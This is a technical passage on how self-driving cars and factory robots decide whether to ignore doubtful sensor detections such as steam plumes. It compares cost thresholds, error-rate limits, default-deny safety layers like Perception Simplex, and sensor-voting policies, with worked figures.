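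A second "harmless" verdict from a camera frame taken a tenth of a second later may lower p very little. The two frames show nearly the same cloud from nearly the same angle, so a person hidden in the first is probably hidden in the second. If the second verdict always repeated the first, it would not change p at all. The second verdict would divide the odds by another 200, bringing p down to about 5 in 10 million at the 2% base rate, only if the errors in the two frames were independent.

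### Slowing down as a third option

Most cars can also slow down and keep looking, as Beller's does. Suppose slowing costs 0.05 + 500p on the same scale. The 0.05 is for lost time, a twentieth of the cost of a needless stop. The 500p is the remaining expected harm, 5% of that from driving on, because the car usually stops in time if the object proves solid. The table compares the three options.

| Probability that the object is solid | Cost of driving on | Cost of slowing | Cost of stopping | Best choice |
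|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Drive on |
| 1.02 in 10,000 (2% base rate) | 1.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Slow |
| 12.5 in 10,000 (20% base rate) | 12.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Slow |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 5.05 | 0.99 | Stop |

Driving on at full speed has the lowest expected loss only when 10,000p is less than 0.05 + 500p, which means p is below about 5.3 in a million. Slowing is best from there up to about 19 in 10,000, and stopping is best above that. The option to slow makes the threshold for driving on about nineteen times stricter, because the alternative to driving on is now a slowdown with a very small loss instead of a stop with a loss of 1.

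This sets a stricter limit on the classifier's errors. At a 2% base rate, the car could drive on at full speed after a "harmless" verdict only if the classifier gave that verdict to no more than about one solid object in 3,900, compared with about one in 200 under the two-action rule. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that two classifiers that lead to the same decisions under one set of costs may lead to different decisions under another, so a good result at the looser threshold does not show that a classifier is good enough at the stricter one.

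Medicine has the same pattern, with a diagnostic test as the third option. In one set of estimates that de Rooij and colleagues report, doctors with no test available would treat an unstable hospital patient for tuberculosis once the probability of disease reached 3.4%. With a test available, they should skip both the test and treatment only if the probability was below 0.08%, more than forty times lower, and treat without testing only if it was above 23%.

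Engineers have proposed similar middle options for cars. In *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal add a "cautious state" in which the car slows down in response to external hazard reports that may be unreliable. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a risk threshold that triggers a safety manoeuvre. It also suggests using several thresholds, either to trigger different responses or to suit different settings, such as motorways and city streets.

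Mild braking can add up. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a false detection by how much speed the braking would take off. In one recorded scene, a false detection that lasted 24 frames and called for mild braking of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s. Another that called for braking of 6.4 m/s² but lasted only three frames scored 9.5 m/s. A designer who counts only hard stops will therefore underestimate how much caution slows the car. On the illustrative scale, slowing for twenty plumes on a winter morning is as bad as one needless stop. If a slowdown lasts much longer than the designer assumed, the 0.05 assigned to it is too low and the threshold for driving on is too strict.

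### How speed and distance move the threshold

The figure of 10,000 cannot be right at every speed. Suppose that it applies at 50 kilometres per hour and that the harm of a collision grows with the square of the impact speed, as the energy does. Suppose also that the cluster is 30 metres away, that the car takes half a second to react and that it then brakes at 7 m/s². If a needless stop costs 1 at any speed, the two-action rule gives these thresholds:

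| Speed (km/h) | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed after braking (km/h) | Harm that braking prevents | Drive on only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 m | No impact | 3,600 | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 21 m | No impact | 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 70 | 37 m | 35 | 14,700 | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 69 m | 84 | 11,700 | 0.9 in 10,000 |

The threshold becomes stricter as the speed rises to 70, then looser again at 100. At 100 the car cannot avoid the collision or slow down much before it, so braking prevents less harm. The looser threshold does not mean that ignoring the cluster is safer. The rule compares only the options left at 30 metres, where a car travelling at 100 can no longer stop in time. A sensible policy therefore limits the car's speed to what its sensors and classifier can support, so that the car decides while it can still stop.

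At 50 kilometres per hour, the car has about 9 metres, or two-thirds of a second, before it must brake. At 30, it has 21 metres, or two and a half seconds. It can use that time to collect more evidence and still be able to stop.

Distance also determines how much harm slowing prevents. If slowing carries a loss of c and leaves a share r of the harm, driving on is best only when p is below c / ((1 − r) × H). In the steam example, r is 0.05 and the threshold is 5.3 in a million. If the cluster were so close that slowing left half the harm, the threshold would rise to 10 in a million. If slowing left nine-tenths of the harm, it would rise to 50 in a million. With the loss from a needless stop still set at 1, slowing is worth considering only if c and r add up to less than about 1. The Waymo car that slowed for a flooded road gained little by it, because it then drove in instead of using the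 extra time to stop.

Steering can also change the result. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, one missed object was a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Avoiding it by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², the highest value the method allows, but a gentle sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough. If the next lane is free, the car can pass the cluster instead of stopping, so it can treat doubtful objects as solid more often.

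Assuming that the harm of a collision, H, grows with the square of speed would be dangerous for some slow machines. At 5 kilometres per hour, this assumption would reduce H to 100 and let the machine drive on even with almost a 1% chance that the object was solid. A tractor or a loaded warehouse truck can crush someone at that speed, so its designer should keep H high.

### Setting a limit on the error rate

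A designer can also set a limit on dangerous errors without putting a number on how bad a collision would be. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, ISoLA 2024) applies this idea to guard conditions, which are logical tests that must come out true before the car begins a critical manoeuvre, such as steering into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The designer sets a maximum rate, θ, at which the test may come out true when it should be false. Among the tests that meet this limit, the designer chooses the one with the greatest availability, meaning the one that most often allows the manoeuvre when it is justified.

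They start from the premise that perception alone is not reliable enough. In poor visibility, they note, detection rates often fall below two-thirds and classification accuracy easily drops below 90%, while the public expects an automated car to make dangerous mistakes far less often than that. But a guard condition combines many separate observations, and a designer can rewrite it so that single errors matter less.

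Fränzle and Hein show this with a grid of 15 cells in front of the car. They assume that any flat obstacle large enough to matter covers exactly six cells, so whenever at least one cell is occupied, at least six are. Testing for at least one occupied cell and testing for at least six therefore give different results only when the classifier makes mistakes. In their example, the classifier detects 85% of occupied cells but also reports 20% of empty ones as occupied. When there is no obstacle, the one-cell test reports one 96.5% of the time and the six-cell test only 6.1% of the time. When there is one obstacle, the six-cell test still detects it 83.4% of the time.

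In this example the car steers around an obstacle when it detects one, so the dangerous error is a false detection. For removal the critical manoeuvre is driving on, and the dangerous error is a missed obstacle. The same figures then look quite different:

| Occupied cells needed to stop the car | Real obstacles the car ignores | Clear roads on which the car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 3.5% |
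| 3 | 0.1% | 39.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 16.6% | 93.9% |

If the designer allows the car to ignore up to 0.5% of real obstacles, the three-cell test is the best of these. It meets that limit, but the car still stops on 60% of clear roads. The six-cell test, which worked well for steering around an obstacle, would make the car ignore one real obstacle in six.

For more complicated conditions, Fränzle and Hein propose an automatic method that lists every combination of observations and finds those that cannot occur in reality. The guard condition's answer for these combinations makes no difference when perception is correct, so the software is free to choose it. Each choice adds a known amount to the rate of dangerous errors and to availability. Integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the choices that give the most availability within the limit, or shows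 that no rewriting can meet it. The list doubles with every added observation and becomes impractical well beyond 20 observations, so they group similar combinations. They had not finished implementing the method and reported no experiments.

The large gains also depend on the assumption that errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein expect neighbouring cells to share errors in practice and leave this to future work. The assumption is particularly doubtful for steam, because one plume can hide a whole person. If the plume makes the classifier miss all six cells at once, counting cells will not help.

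A limit on θ also does not determine p, because p depends on the base rate too. At a 2% base rate, an object that the three-cell test lets the car ignore has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being solid, which satisfies the two-action rule at the original costs. At a 20% base rate, the chance rises to about 6 in 10,000 and no longer satisfies the rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the example limit in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, as a number of collisions per distance. Comparing a limit per obstacle with a limit of that kind also requires knowing how often the car meets such clusters.

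Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification. In *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026), Huang points out that a classifier tuned to meet the limit exactly on its training data will, on average, exceed it on new data, because the tuning also fits chance patterns in the training set. Huang corrects the threshold by repeatedly splitting the data in half, tuning on one half, and measuring how much worse the result is on the other. A designer who wants no more than 0.5% of solid objects called harmless should therefore aim for a lower rate during training.

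### Whether an injury can have a price

Many people would object to the figure of 10,000. Nobody can measure how many needless stops are as bad as one broken leg. Some would also say that the comparison is wrong in principle, because the person in the steam gets no benefit from the passengers' smoother ride and never agreed to the risk. Huang makes the point about measurement for medical screening, where harms such as anxiety and pain "resist precise cost quantification". This difficulty is one reason to limit an error rate instead.

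Any threshold implies a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody writes it down. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at his threshold are four to one. The same calculation applies to Beller's example thresholds. A designer who lets a car drive on when it is 95% sure of a cloud is treating a collision as no worse than 19 needless stops. At 99% the figure is 99 stops, and at 90% it is 9. These figures assume that the decision is final. If the car can still stop later, the implied figure is higher, but the designer would have to show that it can.

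Setting a limit on an error rate still means deciding how much each error matters. In *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021), Tian and Feng show that, under conditions that often hold, minimising one error rate within a limit on another is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of the two. The limit determines the weight, and the cost it implies for each error also depends on how common that kind of case is.

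The grid example shows how a limit on the error rate implies a judgment about how much worse a collision is than a needless stop. If 2% of 10,000 clusters are solid, moving from the three-cell test to the four-cell test would prevent 2,450 needless stops and make the car ignore 1.4 more real obstacles. A designer who refuses this change is treating a collision as worse than 1,750 needless stops. If 20% are solid, the same change would prevent 2,000 stops and make the car ignore 14 more obstacles, so refusing it shows only that the designer treats a collision as worse than about 140 stops. The same limit on the error rate therefore commits the designer to a much lower minimum weight on collisions near roadworks, where people are more likely to be in the way.

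A designer who makes a machine always stop is also weighing injury against convenience, in effect giving unlimited weight to avoiding injury. On a fast road, a needless stop may also injure someone, so the designer is often weighing one possible injury against another, and the objection to comparing injury with convenience is somewhat weaker.

The reply doesn't show that 10,000 is the right number, or that the designer is entitled to choose it for everyone on the street. The tuberculosis studies suggest that a calculated threshold can be far from what people accept. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%, whereas the calculated threshold was around 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors judge harm from an unjustified treatment more severely than harm from an untreated disease. In a Rwandan study,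 including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

If people feel the same way about a car that detected someone and then ignored her, H should be higher and the removal threshold lower. A designer can allow for this by repeating the calculation with a range of values for H. If a collision counts as 100,000 needless stops instead of 10,000, the two-action threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the classifier in the steam example misses it by a factor of ten even where only 2% of the clusters are solid.

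## Designs in which anything detected blocks the path

A classifier that can clear a car to continue at full speed must very rarely mistake a solid object for a harmless one. In the steam example, it could mislabel at most about one solid object in 3,900. A default-deny design avoids this requirement by ignoring the label and braking while the car can still stop. The car will sometimes stop needlessly, but the designer can prove properties of its behaviour without knowing how often the classifier is wrong.

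### A simple program that limits a complex one

The idea comes from control engineering. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), as summarised by Crenshaw (2008), describes an architecture called Simplex that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program always sorts correctly, but cannot prove the same of a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if a check prevents it from changing, adding or deleting items, and then reads through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program is late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

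A driving command and the label "steam" are both harder to check than a sorted list. For control systems, Sha therefore checks whether the system would still be stable after carrying out a command, not whether the command is correct. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

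Similarly, a car's main software may drive towards a cloud of steam as long as the car still has room to brake. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour with a cluster 30 metres ahead could travel about 9 metres further while it gathered evidence or the cloud drifted away. After that, a default-deny safety layer treats the cloud as solid.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component. A steam filter could easily break this rule. If it deletes an obstacle's points from the lidar data before the safety layer reads them, both layers miss the obstacle. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two supposedly separate safeguards. Autoware's optional network for labelling points would create this risk if a safety layer relied on its output. The safety layer should read the lidar points before any learned component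 filters them.

### What the safety layer has to find

Perception Simplex applies Sha's idea to obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues start from their proof that a car can avoid a collision without knowing an obstacle's class, and conclude that the safety layer needs only the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting the obstacle. The obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. If the detector places an obstacle too close, the car may brake early but will not hit it. Placing it too far away is dangerous, so the design needs a strict limit on that error.

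Bansal and colleagues point out that a car that detects a wall doesn't need to detect the vehicles completely hidden behind it, because avoiding the wall avoids them too. By the same argument, a car that stops short of a plume of steam also stops short of anyone inside it. A pedestrian hidden in the plume is the hardest case for a classifier, but this car responds just as it would to an empty plume. The argument fails if the plume absorbs the laser pulses instead of reflecting them, because the car then doesn't detect the plume and won't stop for it.

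The design finds obstacles with an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which involves no training. A lidar has a stack of lasers at different angles, so it produces a column of points in each direction. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the ground and calculates the slope from each point to the next one up. A flat road has a slope of zero, and the back of a van has a slope of about 90 degrees. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in the tests), the algorithm marks that point and those above it as an obstacle.

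Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* when this method must succeed. Two neighbouring beams that hit an upright surface are enough. If the slope from the last ground point to the first point on the surface is s degrees, the slope changes by s at the first point and by 90 − s at the second. One of those changes must be at least 45 degrees, which is well above the threshold, so the algorithm finds the obstacle. A single beam is also enough if the slope up to the point it hits exceeds the threshold.

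The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle farther away has to be taller to catch them. The lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's cars, has 64 lasers covering 20 degrees. If they were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres and 41 centimetres apart at 75 metres. The smallest height that the detector is sure to find rises in uneven steps, so the paper draws a straight line above all of them. This gives a simple rule:

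An obstacle at distance x is certain to be found if its height is at least kx + b.

The numbers k and b depend on the lidar, its mounting height and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm may still detect a shorter obstacle, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. For the Waymo lidar, the exact heights beneath the line stay below half a metre out to the sensor's full 75-metre range.

### When the safety layer brakes

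Perception Simplex leaves the main software in control unless it has missed something dangerous. Whenever either layer has new detections, the safety layer goes through its own obstacles one at a time:

1. It checks whether the main software's object list already covers the obstacle. If so, it moves on to the next one.
2. If not, it works out everywhere the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration.
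3. If any of those places overlaps the car's position on its planned path at the same moment, the car brakes.

The design is less strict than it first appears because the check in step 1 only catches obstacles missing from the main software's object list. Suppose a classifier labels a person as steam. If the main software deletes the cluster from the list, the safety layer detects the omission and brakes. If the software keeps the cluster on the list but assigns a low penalty for hitting it, step 1 counts it as detected and the safety layer does nothing.

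In two of the failures described earlier, the main software had detected the obstacle (the utility pole in Phoenix and the pedestrian in Tempe), so the safety layer could have treated it as already handled.

Bansal and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes if the main software has not detected the deer, but stops intervening once it has, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the safety layer cannot compare the two. This is reasonable for a deer, but the same rule gives the main software the final decision about anything on its list, including a person wrongly labelled as steam.

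A designer who wants full default-deny protection should therefore change step 1. The safety layer could count an obstacle as covered only if the planner treats it as something the car must not hit. Alternatively, it could ignore the object list and check the planned path directly against the occupied space. Either change would catch a low score as well as a deletion, but the car would also brake when the main software had a good reason to drive on.

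### How fast the car can safely go

A car can be sure of stopping only if it detects the obstacle far enough away. Let v be its speed, L the delay before braking, a its deceleration and D the distance available. The car travels vL during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so at the highest safe speed

vL + v²/2a = D.

Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0. The positive solution is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

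which is the formula in *Perception Simplex*. For their simulations, Bansal and colleagues assume a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, and get a safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 kilometres per hour. Working backwards, the car travels 0.18 metres during the delay and 20.91 metres while braking. With the paper's safety margin of 0.1 metres, the detector has to guarantee that it will find an obstacle at about 21 metres. The obstacle they have in mind is 0.75 metres tall, like the back of a saloon car.

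The simulated lidar can measure distances of up to 100 metres, but the gaps between its lasers limit the speed. It has only 32 lasers spread over about 41 degrees, too few to guarantee finding such a low obstacle farther away. The Waymo lidar has finer resolution and could support a much higher speed.

A delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. In the paper's measurements, the safety layer's calculations took about 8 milliseconds on average, but their worst-case times add up to 48 milliseconds. Allowing for that worst case would lower the safe speed by only about 1 kilometre per hour. But the total delay includes waiting for the next lidar scan and for the brakes to respond, so the table also shows the half-second delay from the earlier steam example. For bad weather, the table uses the paper's rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

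| Lidar and weather | Guaranteed detection range | Safe speed with a 0.01 s delay | Safe speed with a 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lidar, clear, 0.75 m obstacle | 21 m | 64 km/h | 52 km/h |
| Simulated lidar, haze | 10 m | 44 km/h | 32 km/h |
| Simulated lidar, dense fog | 1 m | 13 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Waymo lidar, clear, 0.5 m obstacle | 75 m | 120 km/h | 108 km/h |

When the delay is short, the safe speed grows with the square root of the range, so doubling the speed takes about four times the range. The minimum height matters just as much, because someone lying in the road is much lower than 0.75 metres and the simulated car could not rely on finding that person at 21 metres. Bansal and colleagues leave the choice of height to regulators. Choosing a lower one would in effect lower the speed limit for every car with the same lidar.

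### What the tests found

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the 202 in the Waymo dataset's validation set. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were at risk of a collision and far enough from the car for the method to apply. An obstacle counted as detected only if the detector's output covered at least 75% of the obstacle's width as seen from the car and overestimated the distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

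An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections and left 163 possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases they decided the dataset's label was wrong, because the box was larger than the real object or out of position. In the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

This is good evidence that the method works in clear weather, but it is weaker than the total suggests. Each object was counted again in every new frame, so there were far fewer than 7,565 different obstacles. All 10 split detections, for example, were of one vehicle in consecutive frames. The people who designed the test also reviewed the possible misses, and they resolved every one in the detector's favour.

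The researchers then ran 2,400 simulations with Baidu's Apollo as the main software. A car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, and one of ten starting distances, from 10 to 100 metres. They repeated each combination ten times in three set-ups:

- The main software drove alone.
- The car braked from the first moment, as a best case for safety.
- The safety layer was active, but the researchers hid the obstacle from the detections that the main software passed to it.

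Below 17.71 m/s, the car with the safety layer did as well as the car that braked from the start, but above that speed it had more collisions. Even below that speed, the test does not show that the safety layer prevents every collision, because some starting positions leave no room to stop. At 15 m/s, for example, a car needs 15 metres to brake, so one that starts 10 metres from the obstacle cannot avoid hitting it.

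Only 300 of the 800 runs with a hidden obstacle began below the safe speed, and all of them involved the same kind of obstacle in the same position. They support the calculation for a stationary vehicle but don't show how the car would behave on a cold street full of steam.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away. It does not cover people walking across the road, although step 2 of the loop does allow for movement. A car travelling at 17.71 m/s takes about 2.4 seconds to stop, in which time someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 3.5 metres. To extend the guarantee to pedestrians, the car would have to assume that anyone that close to its lane might step into it, so it would have to slow down beside almost every busy pavement.

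The guarantee also assumes that the lidar works and that every pulse that hits something solid comes back. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can break this assumption, as can smoke, fog and steam. An obstacle must also be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 17 centimetres at the Waymo lidar's full range. A chain across a gate is wide but thin, so at 30 metres it could hang between two beams. A default-deny design would not stop for the chain until the car was closer, when it might be too late.

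The method also needs a lidar point on the ground in front of the obstacle. The nearest ground point that Waymo's main lidar can detect is 6.7 metres away, so the researchers excluded anything closer from their test. They suggest covering this area with extra sensors mounted lower on the car. The method would need those sensors to detect a person lying beside a stationary robotaxi, as in the Zoox recall.

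The safety layer itself has another gap, because the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The layer also uses the later steps of Depth Clustering, which group the points and filter out noise, partly to reduce false alarms. In principle, these steps could discard an obstacle that, according to the proof, the detector must find. They aren't learned, so this would not be removal in the strict sense, but the effect on the planner would be the same. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to extend the proof.

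The proof also doesn't limit false alarms, and neither paper measures how often they occur. The dataset test looked only for missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues report some extra braking but little effect on speed in a simulation with an obstacle in the next lane. They also note that in some of the faster simulations, false detections caused early braking that happened to help the car avoid the obstacle.

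A designer would need to measure this rate before using the method. If a lidar scans ten times a second and the detector wrongly finds an obstacle in the car's path in one of every 10,000 scans, the car would brake needlessly 3.6 times an hour. Most of these false detections might last only one scan and cause a brief jolt, but steam could cause a much longer stop. Waiting for several scans to agree would remove many of the jolts, but it would lengthen the delay L and so lower the safe speed.

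In an emergency the safety layer can only brake, so the car cannot continue its journey until the main software recovers or the obstacle goes away. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that the original design can make a car perform much worse even when its main software has no faults. Stopping is also not safe for every machine. An air taxi has to avoid obstacles while it is still in the air, so the design in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) covers control as well as perception.

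### Factory robots and hidden space

Factories have used default-deny designs for much longer. A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and an area scanner sweeps a laser across a flat zone, usually near the floor. If anything breaks a beam or enters the zone, the machine slows or stops. Neither device distinguishes a person from a cardboard box.

Newer systems monitor the whole space around a robot in three dimensions. Clara Vu, chief technology officer of the American company Veo Robotics, describes her company's system, FreeMove, in The Robot Report. Its sensors sit around the edge of the robot's work area and measure distance with infrared light. Each has two imagers that view the same scene, so the system can check one against the other at every pixel.

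Most software that uses such measurements divides space into empty and occupied. Vu considers this unsafe, because dark fabric may reflect so little infrared light that the sensors cannot detect someone's legs. FreeMove adds a third category:

| Category | What the sensors measured | How the robot responds |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | They can see something behind the space | It may move normally |
| Occupied | They can see something in the space | It treats the object as a person, unless it is a known workpiece or too small to contain one |
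| Unknown | They get no return from the space and cannot see through it | It treats the space as occupied |

The third category also covers space hidden behind the robot's arm or a large workpiece, where someone might be reaching in. FreeMove therefore already follows the rule that the traffic officer collision suggested for cars.

The system also doesn't need to recognise people. It treats any object large enough to contain a person as a person, unless an engineer labelled that object as a workpiece during setup. The engineer makes this exemption in advance for a particular object in a controlled space, so it doesn't depend on a classifier while the robot is running. Some factory machines also use muting, which briefly suspends a protective device, for example to let a pallet pass.

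On the road, the same approach would deal with steam that absorbs laser pulses. If the lidar detected the road or a parked car through the plume, the car could treat the space along those lines of sight as empty. If the pulses disappeared, the space would be unknown and the car would stop. But pulses often disappear outdoors for harmless reasons. In a factory they can hit the walls or floor, while outdoors a pulse aimed above the horizon may hit nothing. A missing return from the road surface is more informative, because the pulse should have hit something, although a wet road can also reflect it away from the sensor. Hidden space is also far more common on the road, where every parked van conceals some. A car designed to allow for a person stepping out from behind each one would have to drive very slowly.

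### What the stops cost a factory

Traditional industrial robots have to shut down whenever a person enters their work area, as Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues note in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*. The working time lost depends on how often this happens. As an illustration, if an operator enters 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each visit stops the robot for 90 seconds, the factory loses half an hour, or about 6% of the shift. A factory can measure its own figures from the robot's log.

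Monitoring the distance between the robot and the person can reduce this loss, because the robot may keep moving while the person is far enough away. Vu explains that the minimum distance has to cover how far the robot travels before it stops and how far the person could move in that time. A robot that stops faster can therefore work closer to people. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres if it takes half a second to react and stop, and 1.6 metres if it takes a full second.

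Unlike Perception Simplex, this method explicitly allows for people walking towards the machine. It can do so because the robot stays in one place and its designers control the surroundings. A factory can also fence off the robot or move a sensor to remove a blind spot, while a car has to deal with whatever is on the street.

Production also falls when the sensors can't see part of the workspace. If a tall workpiece hides an area close to the robot from the sensors, the robot must behave as though someone were standing there. A sensor on the other side of the workpiece may solve the problem without weakening the rule. On the cold street, a second lidar might do the same if its position let it see the road behind the plume.

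Light curtains and area scanners also make a factory's layout harder to change. An Intel case study of FreeMove describes a manufacturer that had to spend a few weeks removing them, repeating the risk assessment and testing everything again before it could change a robot's tools. Fabricating & Metalworking (2021) reports that covering every place a person could go may require several 2D scanners. Both accounts promote FreeMove as the cheaper alternative, so they are better evidence that these problems exist than of how much a factory would save by switching.

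## Policies that let learned perception relax the plan

A factory can often stop a robot for everything its sensors detect, because no traffic queues behind it. Companies that build cars and mining machines have been less willing to accept needless stops, and have designed rules that let the machine carry on when its software rates a detection as doubtful. The table ranks seven of these override policies from least to most permissive.

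| Policy | What happens to the detection | What must go wrong before the machine hits something solid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow down but keep the object | It stays on the map as a possible obstacle | The software keeps misjudging it at close range, or the machine is still too fast to stop |
| 2. Wait for confirmation | The planner receives it only after repeated detections | The sensor keeps losing the object, or the wait uses up the braking distance |
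| 3. Require a second sensor to agree | It counts only if another sensor also detects it | The second sensor misses it |
| 4. Discount by location or reachability | The planner ignores it in a place known to be harmless, or out of reach | Something solid stands in the harmless place, or moves in a way the rule excludes |
| 5. Lower the collision cost by class | It stays on the map with a smaller penalty | The classifier chooses the wrong class, and avoiding the object costs more than the reduced penalty |
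| 6. Delete by class | It disappears from the map | The classifier chooses the wrong class |
| 7. Drop the disagreeing sensor | Everything that sensor detected disappears | The remaining sensors miss the object |

The ranking reflects how much information the machine keeps under each policy. A car that slows for steam keeps the cluster on its map, while a car that stops using its lidar loses every object that only the lidar detected. The settings also matter. A long wait for confirmation at motorway speed can be more dangerous than deleting dust at walking pace. Asking a person whether the way is clear has no fixed rank because a machine can combine it with any of the seven policies.

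### Slowing down and waiting

Slowing down gives the car time to observe the cluster for longer. At 10 miles per hour, with a half-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs less than 4 metres to stop. If it reaches that speed 30 metres from the cluster, it has almost six seconds before it must decide whether to stop. It would hit someone only if it misjudged the cluster from a distance and kept misjudging it up close, which is still possible if the plume hides the person throughout.

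Waiting for confirmation filters out brief sensor ghosts but does little about steam, which a lidar may detect in every frame. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a post about using radar to trigger the brakes, describes comparing several radar snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart to tell real objects from spurious reflections.

The delay is longest for objects that are hard to detect. If a rule requires three detections in a row and the sensor picks up an object in 90% of snapshots, the rule takes 3.7 snapshots on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 5 metres. If the sensor picks up a thin chain in only 60% of snapshots, the average rises to 9.1 snapshots and almost 13 metres. These averages assume the snapshots are independent, but missed detections tend to come in runs, so some waits would be much longer.

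A designer can limit the danger by basing the wait on distance instead of a fixed time. With a half-second reaction, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 55 metres for a gentle stop at 2 m/s² and 21 metres for a hard one. If it first detects an object at 75 metres, it has 20 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to confirm the detection and still stop gently. If it is still unsure at 55 metres, it can start braking gently and keep checking. Uber's one-second delay lacked this protection because it began only when a collision was already imminent.

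### Agreement from a second sensor

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a conditionally automated driving system that calculates safety constraints separately from each sensor. The system switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates constraints from at least two sensors, so one sensor's data alone cannot trigger the switch. The main driving channel also considers constraints based on all the sensors together, so it may still respond to an object that only one of them detects.

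The advantage of such a rule is easy to calculate if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors misses one solid object in 1,000 and reports a false obstacle on one clear road in 1,000.

| Rule for stopping | Solid objects missed | Clear roads with a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two of the three must agree | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
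| All three must agree | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Amnon Shashua, head of the driving-technology company Mobileye, made the same point about needless stops in a 2025 talk. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that letting any one of three sensors trigger the brakes triples the chance of unnecessary braking.

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop and 2% of encounters involve something solid, the two-of-three rule has about a fifth of the expected harm of letting any single sensor stop the car. But this advantage disappears if two sensors miss the same solid object more than about 15 times in a million, only five times the rate expected if the sensors failed independently.

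*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye researchers, allows for some dependence between subsystem failures. If each of three subsystems misses a danger with probability at most p, a majority of them miss it with probability at most 3cp². The factor c measures how far the failures are from independent, and equals 1 when they are independent.

Steam could make c very large. Suppose that each subsystem fails in one situation in 10,000, always in steam, and that steam is present in one situation in 1,000. Each subsystem then fails in 10% of steamy situations. Even if the failures are independent within steam, any two subsystems fail together in 1% of steamy situations, or one in 100,000 of all situations. If the failures were independent across all situations, that rate would be one in 100 million, so c is 1,000.

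A missing return from a second sensor may also be weak evidence that nothing is there. According to Tesla's post, people appear partly translucent to radar, and wood and painted plastic are almost as transparent to it as glass. A radar could therefore fail to confirm a wooden pole or plastic barrier that the lidar had detected correctly. Before using a second sensor to dismiss a detection, a designer should measure how often that sensor detects each kind of solid object the machine might meet.

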